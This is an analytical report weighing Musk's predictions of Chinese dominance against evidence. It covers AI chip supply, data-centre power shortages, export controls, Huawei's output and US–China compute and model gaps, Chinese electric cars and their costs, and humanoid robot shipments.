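Musk predicted that towards the end of 2026, manufacturers would produce chips faster than companies could switch them on, and that "the chips are going to be piling up".

Many American data centres are late. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports figures from the energy research firm Currence, which tracks 777 large projects. Developers had planned to open about 16 GW in 2026, but by July only about 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW, or 69%, showed no sign of it. Currence expected 30% to 50% of the planned capacity not to open that year. Its figures suggest a higher share, because a site takes 12 to 18 months to build.

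Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". The analysts expect American developers to have about a third less power through 2028 than they would need to run all the chips sold in that period. Bryant also attributes delays to shortages of equipment and skilled workers, local opposition and inexperienced developers, who are building almost half of the planned capacity.

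There is much less evidence of chips lying idle. 华尔街见闻's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (2026) reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service, but these normally include half-finished buildings as well as chips. Bryant notes that Amazon buys its servers only a few months before a data centre opens. If other companies do the same, a power shortage will lead them to postpone orders before unused servers pile up in warehouses. Nvidia has warned investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results.

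Those postponed orders hadn't created a surplus by late November. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still describes demand as greater than supply. If many chips were sitting unpowered, their owners would be trying to sell them and buyers could easily find some. High rents for working data centres, such as those SpaceX charges, don't show whether there is a chip surplus, because a shortage of either chips or power would raise them.

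America's largest sites have also kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven. Power therefore grows about 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold. Computing capacity per unit of power rises by about 40% a year, which matches Epoch's estimate of the yearly improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency. A company that is short of power can get more computing by replacing old chips, because new ones do about 2.7 times (1.4³) as much work per kilowatt-hour as chips that are three years older.

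On-site generation is the other main way around the shortage. Currence found that fewer than 10% of announced projects would rely wholly or partly on their own power, but these account for nearly half of the announced capacity. Those figures include capacity that has not been built. OpenAI's Stargate programme planned more than 9 GW by 2029 and had 0.3 GW running in April 2026.

Musk was right that power would delay American data centres in 2026, but as of early December chips had not piled up as he predicted. That could still happen in 2027 or 2028 if Morgan Stanley's forecast holds.

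#### The memory shortage

Musk himself named another bottleneck, memory. He said it was his biggest concern for his longer-term plans, and he saw a clearer path to making enough logic chips, which do the calculations, than to making enough memory for them.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by stacking ordinary memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Every stack uses factory capacity that could have made memory for phones and computers. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity.

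If Musk is right about a memory shortage, fewer AI chips should sit idle than he forecasts. Manufacturers can't finish an AI chip without memory, and the fewer chips they finish, the less electricity their customers need.

### What export controls keep from China

The United States restricts sales to China of AI chips, the memory they use and the machines that make both. It has barred Nvidia's best chips since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased this slightly and began considering applications, case by case, to sell the H200, a powerful chip from an older generation, subject to a volume limit and a 25% charge. Nvidia still can't legally sell its most capable chips in China, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

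Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%, according to IDC counts cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the corresponding market shares. American rules explain only part of the fall, because the Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips. Chinese suppliers now have more than half of the market, but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

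Smuggled chips add to China's legal supply. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At around $40,000 a chip, the difference would buy about 80,000 chips. That is small compared with Nvidia's legal sales, but Malaysia is probably not the only smuggling route.

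#### The ban on ASML's best machines

Musk says China lags in chips because it lacks ASML's machines. When Collison asked whether China could have bought them until fairly recently, Musk said no. He was right about the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch government has never let ASML ship to China. But Chinese chipmakers bought many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and still depend on them.

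EUV machines use light of a much shorter wavelength (13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the best DUV machines), so they can print finer patterns in one exposure. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes finer patterns with DUV machines by printing a layer in several passes. Each extra pass slows production, costs money and adds another chance of a defect.

Epoch AI estimates in a report on Huawei that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects the twofold gap to last through 2030, because TSMC's processes will improve too and Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready before then.

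Some evidence supports Musk's view that a Chinese breakthrough is closer than outsiders think. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

#### Huawei's output in 2026

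Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes most of them. Epoch compares chips of different strength by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022.

| Epoch's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 0.25 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 0.15 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 0.04 |

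Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's total computing power would be only 6% of Nvidia's. Council on Foreign Relations analysts write that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The analysts' estimate for imports is more plausible. They calculate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those imports would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

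Memory limits Huawei's output more than SMIC does. Epoch thinks that 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips use a slower type of memory, which Chinese companies can make in quantity, and that another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will have to find other memory for about a third of its chips before it can increase output.

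### Could China make "pretty compelling chips" by 2030?

In February, Musk forecast "pretty compelling chips in three or four years", which would be between early 2029 and early 2030. Huawei's plans provide a rough check on that forecast. The company intends to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, and the second, the Ascend 970, is due at the end of 2028.

Today's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, so the 970 should do about 8 quadrillion. Nvidia's B300, already on sale, does 13.5 quadrillion. In raw calculation, the 970, the best Chinese chip of late 2028, would be about 60% as fast as an American chip from three years earlier.

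Huawei's chips compare much better on memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching data, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. Huawei plans to give the 970 a memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second, well above the B300's 8. Epoch estimates that Huawei's current 950DT offers as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, although Epoch had to guess the Huawei chip's price. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run models for users could find such chips compelling by Musk's date.

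Huawei's software is a further weakness. Programmers have used Nvidia's tools for almost twenty years, and Huawei's are far less mature, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's do. Chinese officials acknowledge the problem. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in May, he called for domestic hardware and software to go from "usable" to "easy to use", according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

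Chip quantity is a harder problem for Huawei than chip quality. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times that year's entire domestic HBM supply would raise the figure to only 11%. Somala and Bye (2026) write in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei has some momentum, since it presented a faster version of its plans in September, but they still think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

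### Each country's share of computing power

Packaging companies in Taiwan handle nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch can use customs records to estimate where the chips go. It estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and that China has about 10%, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has 18% of the chips, which implies that its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

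The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. If a lack of electricity were holding the United States back more than a lack of chips holds China back, that share should have fallen. Companies may have bought some of those chips for sites that aren't ready, but the trend still counts against Musk's argument.

A Chinese estimate gives a narrower gap. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share at 21% and America's at 46%. Such Chinese totals usually include ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. Epoch's totals cover only AI chips, so they are the better guide to who can train and run large models.

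The largest data centres show the same gap. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 largest AI sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 megawatts of computing equipment at Horinger does the work of 81,000 H100s. At that rate, China would need about 2.4 GW to match Colossus 2. China could easily supply that much electricity, since its power plants have a combined capacity of 4,160 GW, but the chips would take more than a year of Huawei's production.

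DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, reportedly plans to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia. Filling it with chips like those at Horinger would take more than half of what Huawei made in 2026. Better chips should be available by the time the centre opens, in late 2027 or early 2028.

Musk said in September that China could close the gap in computing power within two to three years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 a year since 2024. If America's total grows at that rate and is now 7.2 times China's, China's would have to multiply by 4.8 a year (2.5 × 7.2^(1/3)) to match it in three years. By comparison, Huawei's chip production nearly doubled in 2026.

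### How much electricity the data centres use

American data centres probably use about twice as much electricity as Chinese ones, although America has seven times as much AI computing power. China's official category of internet data services used 89 TWh from January to October 2026, which implies about 107 TWh for the whole year, or 1% of the country's generation. The IEA estimated that American data centres used about 180 TWh in 2024. If their use has grown by 15% to 20% a year since, it will be around 240 to 260 TWh in 2026, or between 5% and 6% of American generation.

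The two figures cover different sets of data centres, however. The IEA's estimate covers all data centres, including those that banks, telephone companies and governments run for themselves. Its estimate for China on the same basis was about 100 TWh in 2024. Data centres in the official Chinese category used only about 76 TWh in 2025, so the category must leave out many of them. The ratio between the two countries is 1.8 using the IEA's figures for 2024 and about 2.3 using the mixed figures for 2026.

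Neither ratio is a good measure of AI computing power on its own, because data centres also store photos, stream films and process payments. But if China's data centres produced as much AI computing power per unit of electricity as America's, China should have much more than a seventh of America's total. Weaker chips explain part of the difference, and China probably also uses a larger share of its data-centre electricity for work other than AI.

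### The gap between the best models

Epoch measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = S(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. It can then rank two models that have never taken the same test.

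Epoch measures the gap as the number of months between an American model reaching a given capability and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. American companies had made every leading model in that period.

That average predates the strongest models of late 2026, and a single release can change the gap a lot. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, five points is about four months of progress, and a seven-month lag is about eight points. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released.

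A lag of seven months is surprisingly short, because a sevenfold gap in computing power amounts to a little over two years of growth at 2.5 times a year. Chinese developers make up most of the difference by using their chips efficiently, reading the same research and, in some cases, training their models on the output of American ones. Musk said something similar about AI companies: ideas travel with people, so one lab is rarely more than about six months ahead. He expected the company that could expand its hardware fastest to pull ahead eventually. If he is right, America has the advantage as long as China is short of chips.

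#### What Chinese researchers say

Several leading Chinese researchers are more pessimistic about their country's prospects than Musk. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that American companies could devote enormous computing power to new research, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open-weight models.

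DeepSeek also acknowledged, in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. These remarks agree with Epoch's measurements, and founders don't often volunteer that their products are behind, though people who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

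### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The best American models are closed, and customers pay to use them over the internet. This has given China a narrow lead in downloads. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with about 16% for American developers' models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025).

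American companies also use Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on this, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and say removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

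The worry about American companies relying on Chinese models is reasonable, but these models give China less control than its hold on rare earths does. China can stop magnet shipments, but it can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. American companies depend on China only for the next version, and they could pay for a closed American model instead. The more serious risk is that a model contains a hidden flaw or bias. Open weights make a model easier to inspect, but no one can yet check a large model thoroughly.

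Giving models away also earns little. It can win customers for a company's paid services and it spreads Chinese technology, but Nvidia, which sells chips, has made the largest profits in AI so far.

China leads in open-weight models, but that falls far short of Musk's prediction that it will "utterly dominate". Even in the Chinese forecast for computing power, Wu expects China's share of global capacity to reach only 30% by 2030, well under the half of world output proposed earlier as the test for February 2031. To pass that test in AI, China would need its chipmakers to do far better than Wu expects, or Washington to let Nvidia sell it far more chips.

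## Electric vehicles

Musk's forecast fits electric cars much better than it fits AI. China built almost three quarters of the world's electric cars in 2025, BYD overtook Tesla in battery-electric sales that year, and Chinese exports more than doubled in the first half of 2026. But Musk bases his argument on energy, which makes up only a few percent of the cost of building a car. Tariffs and import rules have also kept Chinese brands out of the United States without any American breakthrough.

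### How big the flood is

Musk's warning to Patel and Collison of a "massive flood of Chinese vehicles" repeated an older one. On Tesla's January 2024 earnings call, he said that without trade barriers, Chinese carmakers would "pretty much demolish most other car companies in the world" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune noted that he had played down the quality of Chinese electric cars in 2011. He also said on the call that the carmakers' success abroad would depend on "what kind of tariffs or trade barriers are established" (The Drive, 2024). In 2026 he said the outcome depended on American breakthroughs instead, but so far trade barriers appear to have mattered more.

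Chinese factories built 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars produced worldwide in 2025, or 73%, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). These totals include plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery that drivers can charge. China would still have a majority without the hybrids, because it builds many more than 6 million battery-electric cars, and the rest of the world built only 6 million electric cars of both types.

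Chinese companies supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide in 2025, while European and North American companies supplied about 15% each, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year*. The share made in China is larger, mainly because foreign companies, including Tesla, also build cars there.

BYD had already passed Tesla's volumes when Patel suggested in the interview that it was "reaching" them. BYD sold more than 2.25 million battery-electric cars in 2025, up nearly 28% (Frost & Sullivan, 2026). Tesla delivered 1.64 million, its second yearly fall in a row, according to Lichtenberg's *Tesla is officially smaller than China’s BYD in EV sales* (2026). In November 2026, BYD's battery-electric sales rose 36% to 322,520, according to 凤凰网's *比亚迪11月新能源汽车销量50.02万辆，纯电同比增长、插混下降* (2026). That is 2.4 times Tesla's monthly average for 2025, though November was BYD's best month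 of the year. BYD's plug-in hybrid sales fell 28% to 170,567 in November.

All of BYD's recent growth has come from abroad. It sold 4.12 million vehicles of both types from January to November 2026, 1.4% fewer than a year earlier. Overseas sales rose 83% to 1.68 million, according to *比亚迪重回月销50万辆！海外大涨、纯电领跑* (周, 2026). Sales in China must therefore have fallen by about a quarter. Overseas sales made up 41% of the total, compared with about 10% in 2024.

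Other Chinese carmakers are exporting to make up for weak demand at home. Total car sales in China fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, while electric-car exports grew by over 120%, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). Total car production fell by only about 6%. Not all the exported cars have found buyers. More than a million of the electric cars that Chinese companies had shipped over the previous 18 months were still unregistered abroad. Some were still at sea, but dealers may have to discount the rest.

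China's share of sales varies a lot by region. The 2025 figures below combine battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids and count every car built in China, whatever the brand.

| Market | Chinese-made share of electric-car sales |
|---|---|
| European Union | just under 20% |
| Southeast Asia | more than half |
| Many countries in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | more than 80% |
| All markets outside China, Europe and the United States | 55% |

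In the European Union, Chinese-owned brands accounted for just over 70% of the electric cars imported from China, which gives them roughly 14% of the market. These brands include the European names Volvo and MG. In Mexico, drivers bought more than 75,000 BYDs in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Why Chinese electric cars cost less

A battery-electric car costs over 30% less to build in China than in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *What Next for the Global Car Industry* (2025). The battery accounts for about a third of the difference. The gap is similar for petrol cars, so China would have an advantage in carmaking even without its cheap batteries.

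#### BYD and Tesla in China

Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap?* compares two similar battery-electric saloons, the BYD Seal and the Tesla Model 3. Both are made in China and use the same type of battery, so the comparison leaves out most of the effect of local wages, energy prices and suppliers. BYD still has a cost advantage of about $4,700 per car.

| Source of BYD's advantage | Dollars per car | Share of total |
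|---|---|---|
| Making more parts itself | 2,369 | 51% |
| Lower spending on research and administration | 1,719 | 37% |
| Government grants | 292 | 6% |
| Paying suppliers later | 214 | 5% |
| Avoiding or delaying licence fees | 50 | 1% |
| Cheaper loans | 12 | less than 1% |
| **Total** | **4,656** | |

BYD makes about 80% of its main components, while Tesla makes 37%. Rhodium assumes that suppliers keep a gross margin of 22%, so BYD's saving of $2,369 corresponds to making about $10,800 worth of parts that Tesla buys. BYD doesn't keep the whole margin as profit, because it must pay for the research and management that a supplier would otherwise provide. But Rhodium counts those costs in the second row, and BYD's are still lower than Tesla's, because its engineers cost less and it spreads their work over more than four million vehicles a year. The second row probably overstates the gap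 in carmaking, because some of Tesla's research money goes into self-driving software and Optimus.

Tesla earns six to seven times as much revenue per employee as BYD, so productivity by this measure doesn't explain BYD's advantage. BYD's figure is low partly because it employs people to make parts that Tesla buys, which makes revenue per employee a poor measure of how efficiently either company builds a car.

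#### Batteries and their chemistry

Most Chinese electric cars use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which need no nickel or cobalt. They store less energy per kilogram than the nickel-based batteries common in Europe and America, but they cost less and last longer. LFP prices have fallen by 40% in five years, according to Yicai Global's *Why Are Chinese EVs Such A Great Deal?*

In the research firm BloombergNEF's annual survey, battery packs cost an average of $88 per kilowatt-hour in China and $145 in North America in 2026, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The average in Europe was $130, according to 陆's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (2026). At these prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would cost about $3,400 less in China than in North America and $2,500 less than in Europe. These averages include batteries for power grids,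 so the savings on car batteries may differ.

*How is the electric vehicle world shifting?*, by the bank UBS, reports a somewhat lower figure. UBS engineers took apart five recent battery cells and found that Chinese-made cells cost about 35% less, or around $2,000 per car. The IEA estimates that more efficient factories explain over 40% of the difference in cell production costs between China and Europe. That advantage comes from more than ten years of mass production, and a competitor can't simply buy it.

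Chinese tax changes will make exported batteries more expensive. China cut the value-added tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will abolish it on 1 January 2027. It also began taxing lithium-ion batteries at 2% in September and will double the rate a year later.

#### Suppliers, speed and scale

Shanghai has 26 battery factories, while Detroit and Nagoya, the centres of the American and Japanese car industries, have one each, according to the IEA. Shanghai's factories can make about 200 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, enough for more than three million cars. The city's carmakers therefore have the same quick access to suppliers as other manufacturers in China's industrial clusters.

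Chinese companies also redesign their cars more often. *Beyond Cost*, a blog post by Tset, which sells cost-estimating software, describes teardowns that found improvements in BYD's parts every year since 2020, while European carmakers planned around much longer cycles. The share of chips in BYD's onboard charger that came from Chinese suppliers rose from 2% in 2020 to more than 60% by 2025.

The largest Chinese electric-car factories can build over a million cars a year, which spreads the cost of buildings and machines across far more vehicles than most foreign plants produce. The IEA notes that subsidies helped them reach that size. The 6% in Rhodium's table leaves out part of the state's contribution, because it includes the grants BYD receives now but not the earlier support that helped BYD and its suppliers grow.

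UBS also estimated in 2023 that BYD could build a Seal in China for $10,500 less than Volkswagen could build an ID.3 in Europe, according to TechNode (2023). That is more than twice the gap between BYD and Tesla in China. The cars differ, but some of the extra gap comes from higher labour and parts costs in Europe.

#### How much electricity matters

Energy makes up only 1% to 4% of the direct cost of making a car, including its parts, according to the IEA. Even free energy would therefore save an American carmaker much less than the 30% it needs to match Chinese costs. Steel and aluminium producers use a lot of energy, and it is about a quarter of the cost of steel, but those materials are only part of the cost of a car. Musk's point about refining is stronger, because cheap battery materials help Chinese manufacturers.

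### The price war and idle factories

Between late 2022 and late 2025, BYD cut the Seal's price in China by 20%, from $30,198 to $24,190. Tesla hardly changed the price of the Model 3, which was still $32,688. BYD could afford the cut. Its profit margins narrowed in 2025, but Rhodium Group found that its margins before interest, tax and depreciation were still higher than Tesla's or Volkswagen's.

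Carmakers pass some of the pressure on to suppliers by paying them slowly. In 2023 and 2024 BYD took an average of 155 days to pay its suppliers and its competitor Leapmotor took 225, compared with roughly 60 for Tesla. A supplier that waits seven months for its money has less to spend on research and new machines, which could eventually damage the supply network that makes Chinese cars cheap. The Chinese government has told carmakers to pay faster, but enforcement has been slow.

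China also has far more car factories than it needs. Much of the idle capacity belongs to foreign brands, whose plants could build over 22 million cars a year but run at 42% of capacity. Western carmakers' share of the Chinese market fell from 62% in 2020 to 35% in 2025, and Renault and Mitsubishi have left. These underused foreign plants therefore support Musk's prediction that Chinese companies would "demolish" their competitors more than they contradict it. But Chinese companies also have underused factories abroad. In 2025 their battery-electric production lines ran at about 20% of capacity in Thailand and below 15% in Indonesia.

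### Tariffs, quotas and software rules

The United States has charged a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars since September 2024. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 also bans cars with Chinese connectivity or self-driving software starting with the 2027 model year, and cars with Chinese connectivity hardware starting with the 2030 model year. The rule covers cars that Chinese-controlled companies build in America, so BYD couldn't get into the market by opening a factory there to avoid the tariff.

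The European Union charges extra duties on battery-electric cars from China, on top of the usual 10%, until the end of 2029. The extra rate depends on the company and was set at 17% for BYD, 7.8% for Tesla and 35.3% for SAIC, which owns MG. Since January 2026, carmakers have been able to offer a minimum price instead, which lets the exporter keep money that would otherwise go to European customs. Volkswagen's Chinese joint venture was the first to apply.

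Those duties don't apply to hybrids, which gave Chinese companies a reason to export more of them. On 1 December 2026 the EU introduced temporary quotas on imports of hybrids, including plug-in hybrids, from most countries. China can export up to about 192,000 to the EU over 200 days, or 350,000 a year, according to Yicai Global's *China Secures EU's Biggest Hybrid Car Import Quota* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU imposes hybrid car import quotas, warning of 'serious injury' to industry* (2026) reports that the EU bars imports above the quotas and that the measure follows an understanding with China in October. China's quota is the largest, ahead of Japan's 171,000, so it limits the growth of Chinese hybrid imports without ending them.

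BYD is responding by building cars in Europe. It plans to open a factory in Hungary by the end of 2026, according to 周. 凤凰网's *比亚迪11月全球销量500170辆 海外大涨31%连涨7个月* (2026) reports that it also plans to buy Ineos's plant in Hambach, France. UBS estimates that such new factories could raise costs by 20% to 25%. They would also shift some of BYD's production from China to Europe, which strengthens the company but reduces China's share.

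In early 2026, Canada agreed to lower its 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm products. The lower rate initially covers about 50,000 cars a year, enough for Chinese brands to open dealerships but not to take over the market. Mexico, by contrast, raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 50% in January 2026, and Brazil has brought back tariffs it had waived.

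### Why protection doesn't help carmakers abroad

A tariff raises the price of a competitor's car in one country but does not change the protected company's own costs. If a Chinese company can build a car for $20,000 and an American company needs $30,000 for a similar one, a 100% tariff raises the Chinese car's price in America to $40,000, ignoring shipping and profit, and the American company keeps its customers. The American tariff has no effect on prices in a third country. If that country charges both companies a 25% tariff, the Chinese car costs $25,000 there and the American one costs $37,500.

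Protection can even widen the gap, because the American company can charge almost $40,000 at home without losing sales to Chinese companies and so has less reason to cut costs. It also needs large volumes to make cheap batteries, but the American market for electric cars is growing slowly. The IEA expects them to make up just over 10% of new-car sales in 2030, whereas the old fuel-economy rules would have required more than 50%. On that path, American battery production would be only about 40% of the capacity companies have committed to build.

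The best argument for protection is that it gives young companies time to learn. Between 2015 and 2019, China largely restricted electric-car subsidies to models with batteries from approved suppliers, nearly all of them Chinese, and CATL and BYD grew under that protection. But they also competed hard with each other in a fast-growing market. America protects its market too, but that market isn't growing rapidly.

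Europe's anti-subsidy duties are meant to offset government support, but in Rhodium's comparison, grants and cheap loans explain less than 7% of BYD's advantage. BYD can pay the duty out of its other cost savings, while European companies exporting from China have struggled to do so.

Tesla has tried another approach by building in China. Its Shanghai factory initially cost about $2 billion, while its smaller factory near Berlin cost more than $5.5 billion. Even so, Tesla's share of the Chinese-made electric cars sold in the EU fell from 30% in 2023 to 10% in 2025. Some of the drop may reflect a shift of production to Berlin, but Rhodium's figures suggest that cheap Chinese suppliers and labour aren't enough to match BYD.

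### In which senses China dominates

China already makes well over half of the world's electric vehicles, the threshold for dominance proposed earlier for February 2031. The IEA expects its share to fall to just below 60% by 2035 as other countries build more, so it should still be above half in February 2031 unless trade barriers tighten much further. China doesn't yet dominate the car market as a whole. Electric models were 24% of global car sales in the first half of 2026, and UBS expects Chinese companies' share of the world car market to rise from 25% in 2025 to 35% in 2030.

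The technical lead is harder to judge. Chinese companies lead in batteries and value for money. Volkswagen has paid $700 million for 4.99% of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng and moved much of its research to Hefei, which suggests it thinks it can learn more from Chinese companies than it can teach them. But Tesla's Model 3 outsells BYD's Seal in China, even though it costs about $8,500 more.

China's control of batteries and their materials will probably last longer than its lead in car production. In 2025 it made over 80% of the world's battery cells and more than 90% of the anode material for electric-car batteries. An American carmaker can buy cells from Korean or Japanese companies, but those companies may need Chinese anode material. The IEA expects China to still make nearly 90% of this material in 2035.

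The word "dominate" fits profit least well. Analysts expect BYD to earn 36.3 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in 2026, according to 中财网's *比亚迪11月销量破50万 海外本地化提速对冲贸易壁垒* (2026). That is only about $1,100 per vehicle sold, even if all of the profit comes from vehicles. Government grants equaled 35% of BYD's net income in 2025, up from 26% in 2024. As with solar panels, much of the benefit of cheap Chinese production goes to buyers.

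## Humanoid robots

Chinese companies made about 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. By output, Musk's forecast has come true in this industry, at least for now. But the market is still tiny, and most of the robots go to entertainers, researchers and schools. No company has yet shown a humanoid that can do a wide range of useful work unaided. Tesla, which Musk expects to lead, has no revenue from Optimus and doesn't expect to make useful robots at scale until late 2027.

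### The three hard problems

Musk thinks Tesla's cars give the company a head start on real-world intelligence, one of the three difficulties he named to Patel and Collison. A Tesla takes in about 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and puts out 2 kilobytes of steering and speed commands, so its software has to keep only the one part in about 750,000 that matters. Musk expects the same methods to work for a robot.

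Patel objected that a robot has dozens of joints to control, and that Tesla trained its cars on millions of hours of human driving, while no equivalent data exists for robots. Musk accepted both points and proposed an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 30,000 robots would practise tasks while millions of simulated robots did the same. Engineers would use the real robots to correct the simulator's mistakes. Tesla may therefore have to build tens of thousands of robots before their software is good enough to sell.

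Software also limits today's robots. Leitech's *Optimus量产在即！远不如中国机器人强大，马斯克是最大优势？* (2026) quotes Fu Yuancheng, an executive at the robotics company 曦诺未来, as saying that current models can output only about ten movement commands at once. A good robot hand has more than 20 independent movements, so companies still use remote control for many precise tasks.

The hand is the hardest part mechanically because it needs so many movements in so little space. By Musk's count, a human hand has 27 or 28 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Each one normally needs an actuator, which combines a motor, gears and electronics, and a finger is too thin to hold several. Tesla puts the actuators in the forearm, where they pull on tendons running to the fingers, as muscles do in a human arm. Musk said each arm has 26 actuators, according to WordSpike's summary of a 2025 interview.

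The tendons in this design stretch and wear, and the touch sensors have to sit close to the surface of the finger, where they are easy to damage. Having more parts also makes a breakdown more likely. If each of the 52 actuators in a robot's two arms had a 99% chance of lasting a year, only 59% of robots (0.99^52) would go a year without an actuator failing. Leitech reports that the third version of Optimus has a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, but that Tesla hasn't yet made its joints and sensors durable enough.

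Manufacturing humanoid robots at scale is difficult because nearly every part is new. A factory can't finish a robot until its last part arrives, so the slowest production line limits how many robots it can make. Musk said output would follow an S-curve, which starts "agonizingly slow", then speeds up and finally levels off.

### Who ships humanoids, and who counts them

Analysts usually count a shipment when a robot leaves its maker for a customer or distributor. The count doesn't show whether anyone uses the robot, and it depends on how the analyst defines a humanoid. Some analysts include robots with a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base.

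The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids for 2025. It credited the Chinese companies AgiBot with 5,168, Unitree with 4,200 and UBTech with 1,000, and the American companies Tesla, Figure and Agility with about 150 each. Unitree itself reported more than 5,500, not counting two-armed robots on wheels.

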